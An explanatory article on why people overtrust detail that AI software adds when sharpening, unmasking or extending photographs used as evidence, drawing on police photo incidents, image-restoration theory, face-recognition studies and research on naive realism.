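# Human overtrust in AI-generated and AI-extended images used as evidence

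## What a machine adds to a picture, and what it means to overtrust it

Overtrusting an AI-extended image means treating detail that software added as if a camera or scanner had recorded it. Programs now sharpen blurred faces, fill in hidden areas and extend a view past the edge of the frame, and their additions can look no different from the rest of the picture. This mistake matters most to operators, the people who must decide or act based on an image, such as detectives, radiologists and drone pilots.

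A police photograph from Auckland, New Zealand, shows the error in a case where the identity of the object is not in doubt. In September 2026, local police announced on Facebook that they had recovered a stolen Fender bass guitar worth $4299. In the photograph, the instrument carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports the explanation obtained by the broadcaster RNZ. The original shot had looked "too blurry", so a staff member used AI to improve the focus, and the software added the Squier logo.

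News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written retelling of RNZ's report, describes commenters who noticed that the logo and the price did not match. They trusted the false logo and took the correct valuation for a mistake. One wrote that the bass was "only worth $600". No police decision depended on the picture, because officers had traced the bass through its serial number. When News Wire published its account, police had not named the tool and RNZ was still asking for the unaltered original, so nobody outside the force could tell how much of the picture the software had redrawn.

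### How much of a picture the recording fixes

Recorded detail is image content determined by a camera's or scanner's measurements. Generated detail is content that an AI model adds based on patterns in its training data. The camera in Auckland recorded a bass with a blurred headstock, and the AI model added the Squier name.

Developers train an image generator by blurring, masking or otherwise corrupting a very large number of pictures, then adjusting the model's internal numbers until its reconstructions come close to the originals. The model learns a prior, a statistical summary of how images usually look, and uses it to fill in whatever is missing or unclear in a new image.

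The same patch of a picture can contain both recorded and generated detail. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows this with satellite images and their low-resolution copies. Its method alters one feature of a sharp image and checks whether the low-resolution copy would change. Replacing buildings in good condition with buildings in bad condition made almost no difference to the copy, so no program could determine from the copy alone which condition was the true one. Removing a group of houses did change the copy, so any program whose output agrees with the data has to put a similar structure back. An enlarged version of such an image can therefore be reliable evidence that a house exists but worthless as evidence of its condition.

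Common operations on images differ in how much they rely on the prior. Raising the brightness changes each pixel by a rule that depends only on that pixel. This can wash out a pale area or lighten a dark one, but it adds nothing from outside the picture. Long before AI, photo software enlarged images with a fixed formula that computes each new pixel from the recorded pixels around it. The formula is the same for a guitar, a face and a brick wall. The enlarged image looks soft, and a brand name cannot appear in it unless the name was in the original.

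Super-resolution also produces a larger, sharper image from a small or blurred one, but it uses a trained model instead of the formula. An image four times as wide and four times as high has sixteen pixels for every recorded one, and many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same small original. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper from Samsung and the University of Waterloo, describes two ways of handling this. Older models in effect averaged the possible pictures and returned a blur, whereas generative models pick one and return it sharp. The blur at least showed viewers where the software had little information. According to the paper, generative models can completely change text in a picture and can turn a face into a different person's. *VHA* (2026), published in October, still describes generative super-resolution as prone to adding unsupported content and altering existing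 details.

Inpainting fills a missing or covered region inside an image. The surroundings partly constrain the fill (a fence that enters the gap on the left and leaves it on the right probably runs through it), but there is no measurement of the region itself. Outpainting extends an image beyond its original frame. The recorded image borders the new area on only one side, so it constrains the new content less the farther that content is from the original edge. A wholly synthetic image is not based on any recording of the scene it shows.

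That ordering depends on the software leaving the rest of the picture alone, and some tools do not. When police in Westbrook, Maine, used ChatGPT to add their logo to an evidence photograph, the program returned effectively a novel image, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). The size of the requested edit is therefore a poor guide to how much detail the software generates.

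An extrapolated image is a real image to which a model has added detail, filled regions or a wider view. Added detail is a hallucination if it looks realistic but does not match the scene. Researchers in image processing sometimes use that word more narrowly. *Hallucination Score* counts a departure from the true image as a hallucination to the extent that people would recognise it as anomalous, and it accepts new texture that nobody would notice as out of place. That standard seems right for a holiday photograph but is too lenient for evidence, because an invented scratch on a car door may look ordinary and still lead someone to identify the wrong car.

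### Extrapolated images and deepfakes

A deepfake, in ordinary use, is a synthetic or manipulated recording that shows a real person or event falsely, usually so that others will take it for genuine. People who suspect a picture tend to ask whether it is fake, which is a good question for deepfakes. It was also a good question in April 2026, when a Facebook page posted an AI-generated image of body bags at the scene of an alleged triple homicide in Hastings, New Zealand. Anyone who learned that the image was fake knew to disregard it. *Police, Netsafe warn about AI photo of body bags at triple-homicide scene* (Gower, 2026) reports the warning issued by police and the online-safety organisation Netsafe.

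Five months later the New Zealand police confirmed the use of AI but called the guitar photograph "genuine". In one sense they were right, since a camera had photographed a real officer, shop and recovered bass, and no one meant to mislead, but the logo was wrong. A sheriff's office in Arkansas gave a similar answer after using AI to tidy the background of a drug-seizure photograph. It insisted that the drugs and money were "all real", but Putman noted in *Ark. sheriff’s office acknowledges AI edits to drug bust social media photo* that the edit had also visibly changed the evidence on the table.

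The share of an image that is generated also does not show whether anyone meant to deceive. In July 2026, police in Spokane, Washington, released a picture of an officer with a rescued dachshund in which only the officer was real. Detectives had made it as a joke, and a supervisor who thought it was real passed it on, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days*. An image that is almost entirely a real recording can still contain one false detail that matters. An operator does better to ask which detail the decision depends on and whether the camera recorded it.

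### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Much of the vocabulary for describing how people trust and rely on machines comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is exposed to loss. Reliance is a behaviour, as when someone makes an arrest, orders a biopsy or steers a drone on the basis of an enhanced image.

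Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool, but it does not determine whether they do. Someone may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or doubt an enhanced picture but act on it because no better one exists. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence about detectives or radiologists. But the distinction between trust and reliance does not depend on who took part, so a survey in which people say they are sceptical of AI pictures cannot show that they would refuse to act on one.

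Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system or image can support. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. The standard terms for the resulting failures are misuse and disuse, respectively, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

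Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated operator is 90% sure of each of a hundred details, about ninety of them will be correct. Lee and See add a requirement they call specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions of a system rather than to the system as a whole. This matters a great deal for extrapolated images because a sharpening tool may be dependable for the outline of a guitar but useless for the lettering on it. A single level of trust for the whole picture will then be too low for the outline and too high for the lettering.

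Automation bias is harder to define, because writers disagree about whether it is a cause or a result. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, treat it as another word for overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list it with complacency among the mental mechanisms that produce overreliance. The causal sense is more useful here. In that sense, automation bias is a tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, as when an officer has the blurred original open beside the sharpened copy and never looks at it. Overreliance is the act of relying too much on the output. Overtrust is a mistaken belief about how reliable the machine is, and it can arise without automation bias, for instance from a misleading advertisement.

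Both of those papers deal with language models, and most of the research behind these terms studies how people accept or reject a system's advice. A sharpened photograph on a police page is not presented as advice. The Auckland commenters trusted a photograph, and they could hardly have had an attitude towards a tool they did not know anyone had used. People can therefore overtrust the software ("it only sharpens") or the picture ("the camera recorded that"), and they can overtrust the picture without having any opinion about AI.

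Researchers also disagree about when an image has misled someone. Many experiments record overreliance whenever a person's final answer follows wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis contrast this with a newer approach, which records the person's judgement before they see the advice and excludes cases where the two already agreed. If a detective suspects the wrong man and then receives an enhanced face that resembles him, the older method records overreliance, but the newer one does not because the detective already held that view. The newer method seems a fairer measure of what the image changed, though it would miss a case in which a false image turned a weak suspicion into an arrest.

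### When acting on a doubtful detail pays

Whether a given level of trust does harm depends on the stakes. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define appropriate reliance as the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose to maximise the expected payoff, and overreliance as anything above it.

Suppose acting on the detail gains 5 if the detail is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, while doing nothing yields 0. If the detail is right with probability *p*, the expected result of acting is 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 20, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. An operator who believes the detail is 95% likely to be right expects to gain 3.75 each time, but if the true probability is 70%, each action loses 2.5 on average.

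Overtrust does not always lead to a wrong action. An operator who believes 99% when the truth is 85% overtrusts the image but is still right to act, with an average gain of 1.25. Undertrust can also cause losses. Someone who believes 70% when the truth is 90% does not act and misses an average gain of 2.5. The threshold for acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake loses 1 instead of 20, because the only action is to knock on a door and ask a question, acting is worthwhile at any probability above about 17%. An enhanced photograph can therefore be good enough for choosing a street for inquiries even if it is far too weak to justify an arrest.

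Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss that a simple error count would combine: relying on the software too often or too rarely overall, and relying on it in the wrong cases. Two operators may each act on half of the enhanced images they receive, but only one may pick the half that the software enhanced well. Telling the other to be more cautious would not solve the problem, because that operator needs a way to tell good enhancements from bad ones.

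It is harder to judge an operator who does everything properly and is still wrong. Suppose a tool was 90% accurate on number plates in tests on similar footage, and the threshold for acting is 80%. The operator acts, but the plate turns out to belong to someone else. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards for judging her reliance on the tool. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate only if the output was correct. The paper objects that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and that it can lead to opposite verdicts on indistinguishable cases, such as two identical loan applications where one borrower later defaults. Under the strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person would alone. The operator acted well by this second standard. She also did not overtrust the tool,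 because she correctly believed it was 90% accurate. The car's owner may still reasonably want compensation.

But if the test footage was clearer than hers and the tool's true accuracy on her images is 70%, she does overtrust it, even though she has decent evidence and hasn't been careless. She expects to gain 2.5 per action but loses 2.5 on average. Overtrust in this sense is a gap between belief and fact, whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

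Whether an operator overtrusted the tool depends largely on what they could have noticed. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it when they see snow. Small lettering is a similar warning sign for generative sharpening. In the Auckland case, checking the lettering would have taken seconds, because the police's caption already named the maker of the bass.

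## Why added detail can look real and be wrong

Researchers call the sharpening of a blurred or low-resolution photograph an inverse problem, because the software has to work backwards from a measurement to whatever produced it. They write the relation between the two as

y = Ax + n

Here *x* is the detailed picture the operator wants, as a long list of pixel values, and *y* is the shorter list the camera recorded. *A* stands for everything that removed detail, such as poor focus, too few pixels or an object in front of the lens, and *n* is noise, the small random errors in a sensor's readings. The software receives *y* and has to produce an *x*.

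### How much a small picture leaves open

Suppose *A* averages every block of four pixels into one, and there is no noise. A coarse pixel with the value 100 could come from four equal greys, (100, 100, 100, 100), or from alternating bright and black pixels, (200, 0, 200, 0). The first might be a bare wall and the second a row of railings. If noise can change the reading by up to 2, any four values that average between 98 and 102 are possible.

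The number of pixel values that the recording leaves undetermined grows quickly as an image is enlarged. A greyscale patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 values, and a 64 by 64 version has 4,096. Each recorded value fixes only the average of sixteen new pixels, so fifteen of them can vary and the sixteenth must bring the average to the recorded value. The recording therefore leaves 3,840 of the 4,096 values undetermined. In inpainting and outpainting, the recording does not fix even the average brightness of the missing region.

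That count overstates the uncertainty in practice, because most ways of filling in the 3,840 values would look like television static, and the prior rules them out. The prior also ranks the fillings that remain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a model with no other clue will tend to produce the wall rather than the railings. This is a sensible default, but the model will tend to produce the wall even when the camera was pointing at railings. Investigators often want to enlarge a picture because of something uncommon in it, such as a scar or a damaged number plate, and the usual pattern is a weak guide to such details.

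An operator can at least check an enlarged picture by shrinking it back and comparing it with the original. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse*, call a result consistent if it passes this check and treat consistency as a necessary condition for trust. They enlarged faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128 and measured the mismatch after shrinking them back. PULSE, an older face-sharpening program, scored 161.1 on their scale, where lower is better, and their own program scored 0.06. Some tools therefore produce images that don't match the pixels the camera recorded.

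New detail can pass the check and still be wrong, since the wall and the railings both pass it perfectly. In the same experiment, a faster version of the program had a mismatch of 0.31, five times that of the slower version, but its faces were closer to the true ones. It scored 24.09 decibels, against 23.16 for the slower version, on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure based on the average squared error per pixel. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. The check also requires knowing *A*. Floros and colleagues knew it because they had shrunk the faces themselves, by a fixed formula, but an operator with footage from a shop camera usually has to guess it.

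### Realism against accuracy

Suppose a blurred character on a number plate is an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. A program could average the two possibilities, which gives a smudge that looks mostly like an 8. It could always return the more likely character, a sharp 8, and be right 60% of the time. Or it could pick at random, returning a sharp 8 60% of the time and a sharp 3 the other 40%. Its pick would then match the true character with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

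The table compares the three programs on many such characters, 60% of which are really 8s. The squared error is measured on the pixels where an 8 has ink (value 1) and a 3 has none (value 0). The last column gives the best possible success rate for someone trying to tell outputs from genuine characters when shown equal numbers of each.

| Program | Output | Right character | Average squared error | Best rate of spotting outputs |
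|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Smudge | No definite answer | 0.24 | 100% |
| Picks the likelier | Always a sharp 8 | 60% | 0.40 | 70% |
| Draws at random | Sharp 8 or sharp 3 | 52% | 0.48 | 50% |

The smudge has the smallest error but is the easiest to recognise as artificial. The random draws have twice its error, yet nobody can identify them as artificial better than chance. Even the program that always returns an 8 can be detected statistically, because it never produces a 3.

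*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this conflict is general. The paper distinguishes distortion from perceptual quality. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between restored images and their originals. Perceptual quality is how closely a program's outputs, taken together, resemble natural images, regardless of whether any output resembles its own original. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality and very high distortion.

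In their notation, the best possible rate of telling outputs from real images is ½*d* + ½. The quantity *d*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the outputs and real images have identical statistics and 1 when they never overlap. It is 1, 0.4 and 0 for the three programs in the table. Blau and Michaeli then define a function

P(D) is the smallest difference between the statistics of outputs and those of natural images that any program can achieve while keeping its average distortion at or below D.

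As D falls, P(D) rises or stays level. This holds for any measure of dissimilarity, so a measure closer to human judgement would not remove the conflict. The result applies wherever the damage to the picture is irreversible, which is typical of super-resolution, deblurring and inpainting. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the two researchers extended the idea to compression, where compressed file size is a third quantity to trade off against the other two.

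Software can make mistakes even if it always returns the most likely picture. Blau and Michaeli assembled images from a hundred small pictures, most of them handwritten digits and some of them blank, and covered them with random noise. Averaging the possible originals gave blurred digits. Choosing the most likely original gave sharp digits at first, but as the noise increased, the program returned more and more blanks, even where there had been a digit. By the same logic, software that always chose the most likely street scene could remove a small object that was really there.

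According to the theorem, no tool can be as accurate as the best blur and also produce images indistinguishable from a camera's. Many tools are far from this limit, and they can still become more realistic and more accurate at the same time.

A program of the second or third kind returns an equally crisp 8 whether the odds behind it were 60% or 99%, so an operator cannot judge how certain the result is from its sharpness. The program could show that certainty separately, for instance with a map of doubtful areas. People reading medical scans need the same information, because scans can also contain hallucinated structures.

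### Rebuilding the face behind a mask

Faces are a hard test because a generated face can be convincing and belong to nobody involved. After internet users wrongly identified a masked federal agent as the newspaper publisher Steve Grove from an AI-unmasked picture, Cooper and Farid (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well commercial tools reconstruct covered faces. For *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, they removed the lower half of 400 faces, evenly divided by gender and among four racial groups, and asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to return the full face. Grok, the tool behind the picture in the Grove case, had no programming interface for image editing, so they used its website and processed only 80 of the faces.

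They also used photographs of 91 United States senators wearing COVID masks, each paired with an official portrait. ChatGPT and Gemini had to reconstruct the part of the face hidden by a real mask.

The researchers scored the results with ArcFace, a face-recognition system that converts each face into 512 numbers and compares two faces on a scale from −1 to 1. To establish what ordinary scores look like, they first scored a pair of photographs of each of 100 people, 9,800 pairs of different people of the same gender and race, and 63 pairs of celebrity look-alikes.

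| Comparison | Mean similarity (standard deviation) | Estimated share above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two photographs | 0.71 (0.07) | nearly 100% |
| Lower half rebuilt by Gemini | 0.52 (0.10) | 97% |
| Lower half rebuilt by Grok | 0.51 (0.10) | 96% |
| Senator's mask removed by ChatGPT | 0.41 (0.16) | 67% |
| Senator's mask removed by Gemini | 0.38 (0.09) | 68% |
| Lower half rebuilt by ChatGPT | 0.34 (0.10) | 51% |
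| Celebrity look-alikes | 0.15 (0.09) | 2% |
| Different people, same gender and race | 0.04 (0.08) | 0.01% |

The scores are from the paper. The last column is a rough calculation from them that assumes each set of scores follows a bell curve. A recognition system reports a match when a score is above a threshold, and on that assumption a threshold of about 0.34 would let through one wrong pair in 10,000. At that threshold, the system would recognise almost everyone from an ordinary second photograph, but it would miss about a third of the unmasked senators and about half of the faces that ChatGPT completed from the top half.

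Every tool scored well above the look-alikes on average, so the completed faces were not random. The visible eyes and brow are real, and they also give some indication of what the rest of the face is like. But the scores of 0.51 and 0.52 are inflated, because the researchers compared each completed face with the photograph it came from, so the top half, the pose and the lighting were all the same. The senators' masked photographs differed from their portraits in pose, lighting and sometimes facial hair. Cooper and Farid consider that test closer to real use, and its scores were lower than Gemini's on the half-faces.

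They also found that both ChatGPT and Gemini did worse on women's faces than on men's. Racial differences varied by model, with ChatGPT scoring higher on South Asian faces than on others and Gemini scoring lower on East Asian faces.

Chance also had a large effect. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times. The similarity to the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.42. At a match threshold of 0.34, only some of these pictures would match the senator, and an operator who generated just one could not tell whether it was a picture that should match. Gemini's scores on the repeated test ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, with a mean of 0.28, so most would fall below the threshold. The two tools also tended to succeed on different people. Across the senators, one tool's scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in the other's.

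The test covers three tools at one point in time, and Grok makes up the smallest part of it. The researchers acknowledge the argument that later models may reconstruct real features better, but they respond that today's models rely on statistical inference, so a face the models unmask is at best a good guess. Better training could improve the guess, because some features of a jaw correlate with features of a brow, but it could not reveal a scar that the mask had covered.

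### What a search of a million faces would return

A similarity score becomes harmful when someone uses it to search a gallery, the collection of known faces that a recognition system checks. If the gallery holds one million people and the threshold lets through one wrong face in 10,000, the system will return about 100 wrong candidates. Suppose the right person is in the gallery and an unmasked picture of them clears the threshold 71% of the time, slightly more often than the estimate for the senators. The list will then average 100.7 names, and the right one will make up about 0.7% of it. There is a 29% chance that everyone on the list is the wrong person, rising to 100% if the right person isn't in the gallery.

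Sorting the list by score would solve the problem for an ordinary photograph, but not for the unmasked senators. If the bell curve holds, the best-scoring stranger among a million would score about 0.42. A second photograph of the same person typically scores 0.71, but the senators averaged only 0.38 and 0.41 against their own portraits, so a stranger would often come first. Raising the threshold to 0.42 would leave about one wrong candidate but exclude the right person more than half the time.

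These figures are based on the assumption that unmasked faces produce false matches at the same rate as ordinary photographs. If the software tends to draw typical chins and mouths, its faces may resemble more people than real ones do, which would make the list longer. A real gallery contains both sexes and all races, which should shorten the list, because the 0.01% rate comes from pairs matched for sex and race. 9,800 pairs are also too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000 directly, so the threshold depends on the shape of the curve where there is almost no data.

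If an officer then compares the hundred faces by eye with the unmasked picture, the comparison is not an independent check. The candidates are on the list because they resemble a partly invented face, and the officer would be looking at the same invented chin.

### Whether enhancement helps face recognition

Unlike unmasking, which adds whole features, most enhancement tries only to clean up what is already visible, but even this may not make faces easier to recognise. In an earlier study, *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, Justin Norman and Farid (2024) examined whether neural networks could restore degraded faces while preserving identity. They later reported that simply applying deblurring and super-resolution tools did not improve recognition.

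Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested software that turns a face towards the camera. In a test resembling a police line-up, they compared each source photograph with another photograph of the same person and the five most similar faces in a large collection. The recognition system succeeded if it ranked the same person first. Without correction, the recognition system ArcFace was right 89.7% of the time and an older system, FaceNet, 76.9%. When CFR-GAN was used to turn the faces, accuracy fell to 80.4% for ArcFace and 58.7% for FaceNet. With NextFace, which builds a three-dimensional model of the head, it fell to 43.4% and 25%. The corrected pictures were more like the frontal portraits that recognition systems handle best, but they had lost some of what made each face distinctive.

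The same study found that enhancement could also help. Running CFR-GAN and then CodeFormer, a program that restores facial detail from a learned stock of high-quality features, moved the right person up the ranking in nearly a third of 30,535 line-ups. But when the researchers did the same to line-ups that the system had already got right, 60% of them went wrong. Using both programs on every picture would therefore do far more harm than good. Using them only on the failures would help, but an investigator can't identify those without the correct answers, which the researchers had. So Norman and Farid also began work on a classifier to predict which images would benefit.

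A Dutch study, *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024), similarly advises against running faces through CodeFormer before face recognition. It measured how far the output of three recognition systems could mislead someone weighing it as evidence, and found that using CodeFormer first made the evidence less reliable. Selecting the best-quality frames from the video worked better.

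*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), however, reports that a generative model raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, with the largest benefit for blurred faces. The researchers tested a single recognition system on clear photographs they had artificially damaged, and they caution that real forensic images usually combine several kinds of damage. The gain is still too large to dismiss. One likely explanation is that a blurred picture can retain a good deal of information about identity in a form that a recognition system trained mostly on clear faces cannot use. An enhancer that converts this information into a familiar form would help without having to invent much. That would also explain why results differ so much between studies, since the benefit would depend on how much of the information survived the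 damage.

According to a reference document from NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, there is no known research on how much investigators use generative tools together with face recognition. The document cites existing forensic standards, which require examiners to base their final opinion on the original image.

### Newer image models

Tests of more recent general-purpose image models did not use face recognition, but they still show a conflict between realism and accuracy. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) compared a Google image model with specialised super-resolution programs. The Google model's pictures had convincing natural statistics, but on a standard set of photographs their PSNR was more than 4 decibels below the best method's, which corresponds to roughly two and a half times the squared error. Squared error is a crude guide for evidence,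 because a slight colour shift across the picture can raise it even when every letter on a sign is reproduced correctly.

*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) found the opposite problem in a later model from the same line. Nano Banana 2 often restored pictures with high visual quality and little loss of accuracy, but in one picture it added a person who was not in the scene. According to the paper, such inventions can occur even when the accuracy scores are good. A small figure in the background covers few pixels, so it barely changes an average over the whole image. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that any particular detail is real.

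### Bringing in more information about the scene

If the recording fits too many possible scenes, a better prior is of limited help. The alternative is to give the software more information about the particular person or place.

*When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026) describes identity drift, in which inpainting a largely hidden face turns it into someone else. Its method guides the model with reference information about who the person is, and it scored higher on identity than the methods it was compared with. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, supply a numerical summary of the person's face from a recognition network, and they also preserve identity better than standard inpainting does. This approach suits someone repairing a damaged portrait of a known relative, but it is dangerous for identifying a stranger.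 The operator would have to supply a suspect's face as the reference, and the finished picture would then resemble the suspect whether or not the suspect was there.

More recordings of the same subject avoid that circularity. In a study described in Lab Manager's *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects*, participants decided whether a clear photograph and a poor one showed the same person. They were more accurate when the poor picture was an average of several pixelated images than when it was a single one, and two computer recognition systems also improved. Each extra frame adds another *y* for the same face, and averaging partly cancels out errors that differ from frame to frame. The smudged 8 was also an average, but of several guesses from one measurement rather than several measurements.

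Earlier images of the same place can similarly help extend a view past the frame. *NeRF-Enhanced Outpainting for Faithful Field-of-View Extrapolation* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for robots and for remote assistants who guide blind people through a building. Ordinary outpainting might add a plausible but nonexistent door beyond the edge of the picture, which would not help someone about to walk there.

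The researchers first trained a neural radiance field, or NeRF, on photographs taken earlier in the same rooms. A NeRF is a network that learns the colour and density of each point in a three-dimensional space and can then render the space from new positions. The researchers used it to render up to 1.63 million views for one scene, each in a narrow and a wide version, and then trained an outpainting model to produce the wide version from the narrow one. Many such models vary their output at random, so the researchers removed that feature to make the same picture always produce the same extension.

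In three computer-rendered buildings, the model widened the view from 90 degrees to about 127, so it supplied three-quarters of the finished image. In one of them it reached a PSNR of 25.94, against 20.59 for the best of three simpler methods. On real indoor footage, where it supplied half of the image, the advantage was much smaller, at 22.40 against 21.02. A NeRF given the exact camera position scored higher in all four scenes, but in practice that position is unknown.

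All three simpler methods also used the earlier photographs, so these results show how best to use knowledge of a scene, but not how much that knowledge helps compared with an ordinary outpainting model that has never seen the building. Rendering a view every metre instead of every five centimetres lowered PSNR in the first building from 25.94 to 22.72.

Yu and colleagues tested only scenes in which nothing moved, and they note that real buildings contain people and that furniture gets rearranged. The extended part of the picture depends on what was there when the earlier photographs were taken. If someone has since left a chair in the corridor, the model may still show the floor as clear, as it was last week.

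## Why people take realistic images as fact

Nothing in the picture marks that clear stretch of floor as older or less certain than the rest of the view. Research on military displays suggests one reason people accept such a picture. Many of us believe we can understand a realistic scene easily, accurately and completely just by looking at it, so we favour realistic pictures even when plainer ones would serve us better.

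### Naive realism

Smallman and St. John (2005), psychologists who designed and tested displays for the United States Navy, named this belief in *Naive Realism*. They define naive realism as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They trace it to a folk theory of vision, in which the eyes take in the world and the mind watches it on an inner screen. If vision worked like that, a designer would only have to put a lifelike scene in front of the user.

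According to Smallman and St. John, people wrongly believe that seeing is easy. It feels instant, but the brain has to work out a three-dimensional world from a flat image, and infinitely many scenes could produce the same image. Software that sharpens a photograph has to solve a similar problem, and both it and the brain rely on assumptions about what is usual. For example, a patch that shades from light to dark could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. The brain assumes that light comes from above, so turning the picture upside down makes a bump look like a hollow.

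People also believe that they see accurately. On flat ground, a patch twice as far away looks half as wide but only a quarter as deep. Smallman and St. John found that people expect depth to shrink at the same rate as width, so they would judge the far patch to be about half as deep as it really is. The mistake appeared in 71% of drawings by a large sample of psychology students. People usually don't notice it because they judge distance well within arm's reach, where every hand movement corrects their judgement.

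The third misconception is that we see everything in view. In an experiment that Smallman and St. John describe, a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carried a door between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a different person took the researcher's place while the door blocked the pedestrian's view. Most of the pedestrians carried on without noticing.

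In the Navy studies, users repeatedly preferred miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft to flat military symbols and expected the realistic models to help, but they were consistently better at identifying the symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Designers had drawn the symbols to be easy to tell apart, whereas real aircraft look alike. A lifelike model also combines facts that a symbol can show separately. In one of the article's illustrations, two model aircraft seem to be flying in the same direction, but one is level and heading southeast while the other is descending and heading east.

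The same thing happened with displays that changed over time. Users monitoring a busy screen often missed changes, and in some conditions they did little better than chance. When Smallman and St. John gave them a plain table of the important changes, response times improved by up to 80% and users stopped missing changes. The researchers then tried an instant replay, which many participants and other specialists had expected to be useful. It was worse than no help, because people who kept watching the replay missed new events on the live display.

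Smallman and St. John summarise their own studies and give few figures, so it is hard to judge how large most of these effects were. They also acknowledge that it is sensible to want realism, because a designer who simplifies a scene may leave out something the user needs.

A later paper with almost the same title, *Naïve Realism* (2011), tested the theory by having people plan a concealed route across hilly terrain. They generally expected to do better with more realism than they needed. Lowering the detail helped because it made the overall shape of the ground easier to see. People with good spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, but those with poor spatial ability needed explicit feedback.

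### What carries over to generated images

Overtrust in an extrapolated image is a mistake about the picture, unlike naive realism, which is a mistake about one's own perception. The Navy displays showed accurate data about real ships, and the errors arose when people tried to read a ship's position or type. A generated image can mislead even someone who reads it perfectly, as it did the Auckland commenters, who had no difficulty reading the word "Squier".

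Generated detail calls for different remedies than realistic displays do, because it was never information about the scene. Smallman and St. John recommend simplifying displays, discreetly supplying what viewers tend to miss, and warning them about likely errors of perception. But redrawing an invented logo as a clear symbol would only make it easier to read. Users also lose the sensible reason for preferring realism, which is to keep information that a designer might have thrown away.

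The three misconceptions could still make such detail more believable. If seeing feels easy, a sharp face may seem to need no interpretation, while a blurred one makes viewers notice that they are guessing. If seeing feels accurate, viewers may trust anything that looks like a photograph as much as the scene itself. If seeing feels complete, an outpainted image may seem to show the whole scene, whereas an ordinary photograph stops at its edges.

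These are inferences from the theory. Smallman and St. John similarly suggest that naive realism may explain why juries often give eyewitness testimony too much weight relative to stronger evidence such as DNA, but they did not test this on jurors.

Several experiments offer indirect evidence on whether realism makes people believe a picture. They used simulated terrain, distorted video, generated instructions, doctored recordings and photographs that researchers had edited. None gave people a sharpened or outpainted picture and asked them to decide what had been in front of the camera. Applying the results to such pictures therefore requires extrapolation, more for some experiments than for others.

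### Realism and reliance in a search for hidden targets

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain below. The simulation showed the terrain at two levels of realism, and cues on the display pointed out some of the targets. The cues were correct either every time or only 75% of the time.

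Cues helped the pilots find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. When the cues were only 75% reliable, both the benefit and the tunnelling shrank, so the pilots were adjusting to how reliable the cues were. More realistic terrain made them rely more on the cues, but only when the cues were reliable.

Relying more on a cue that is always right is not overtrust, although it can do harm if it leaves people less attention for everything else. The result is interesting mainly because the realism was in the terrain and the cue was added separately. If a lifelike background makes people more willing to follow a marker drawn on top of it, it might also make them more willing to believe a face or number plate that software has drawn into it.

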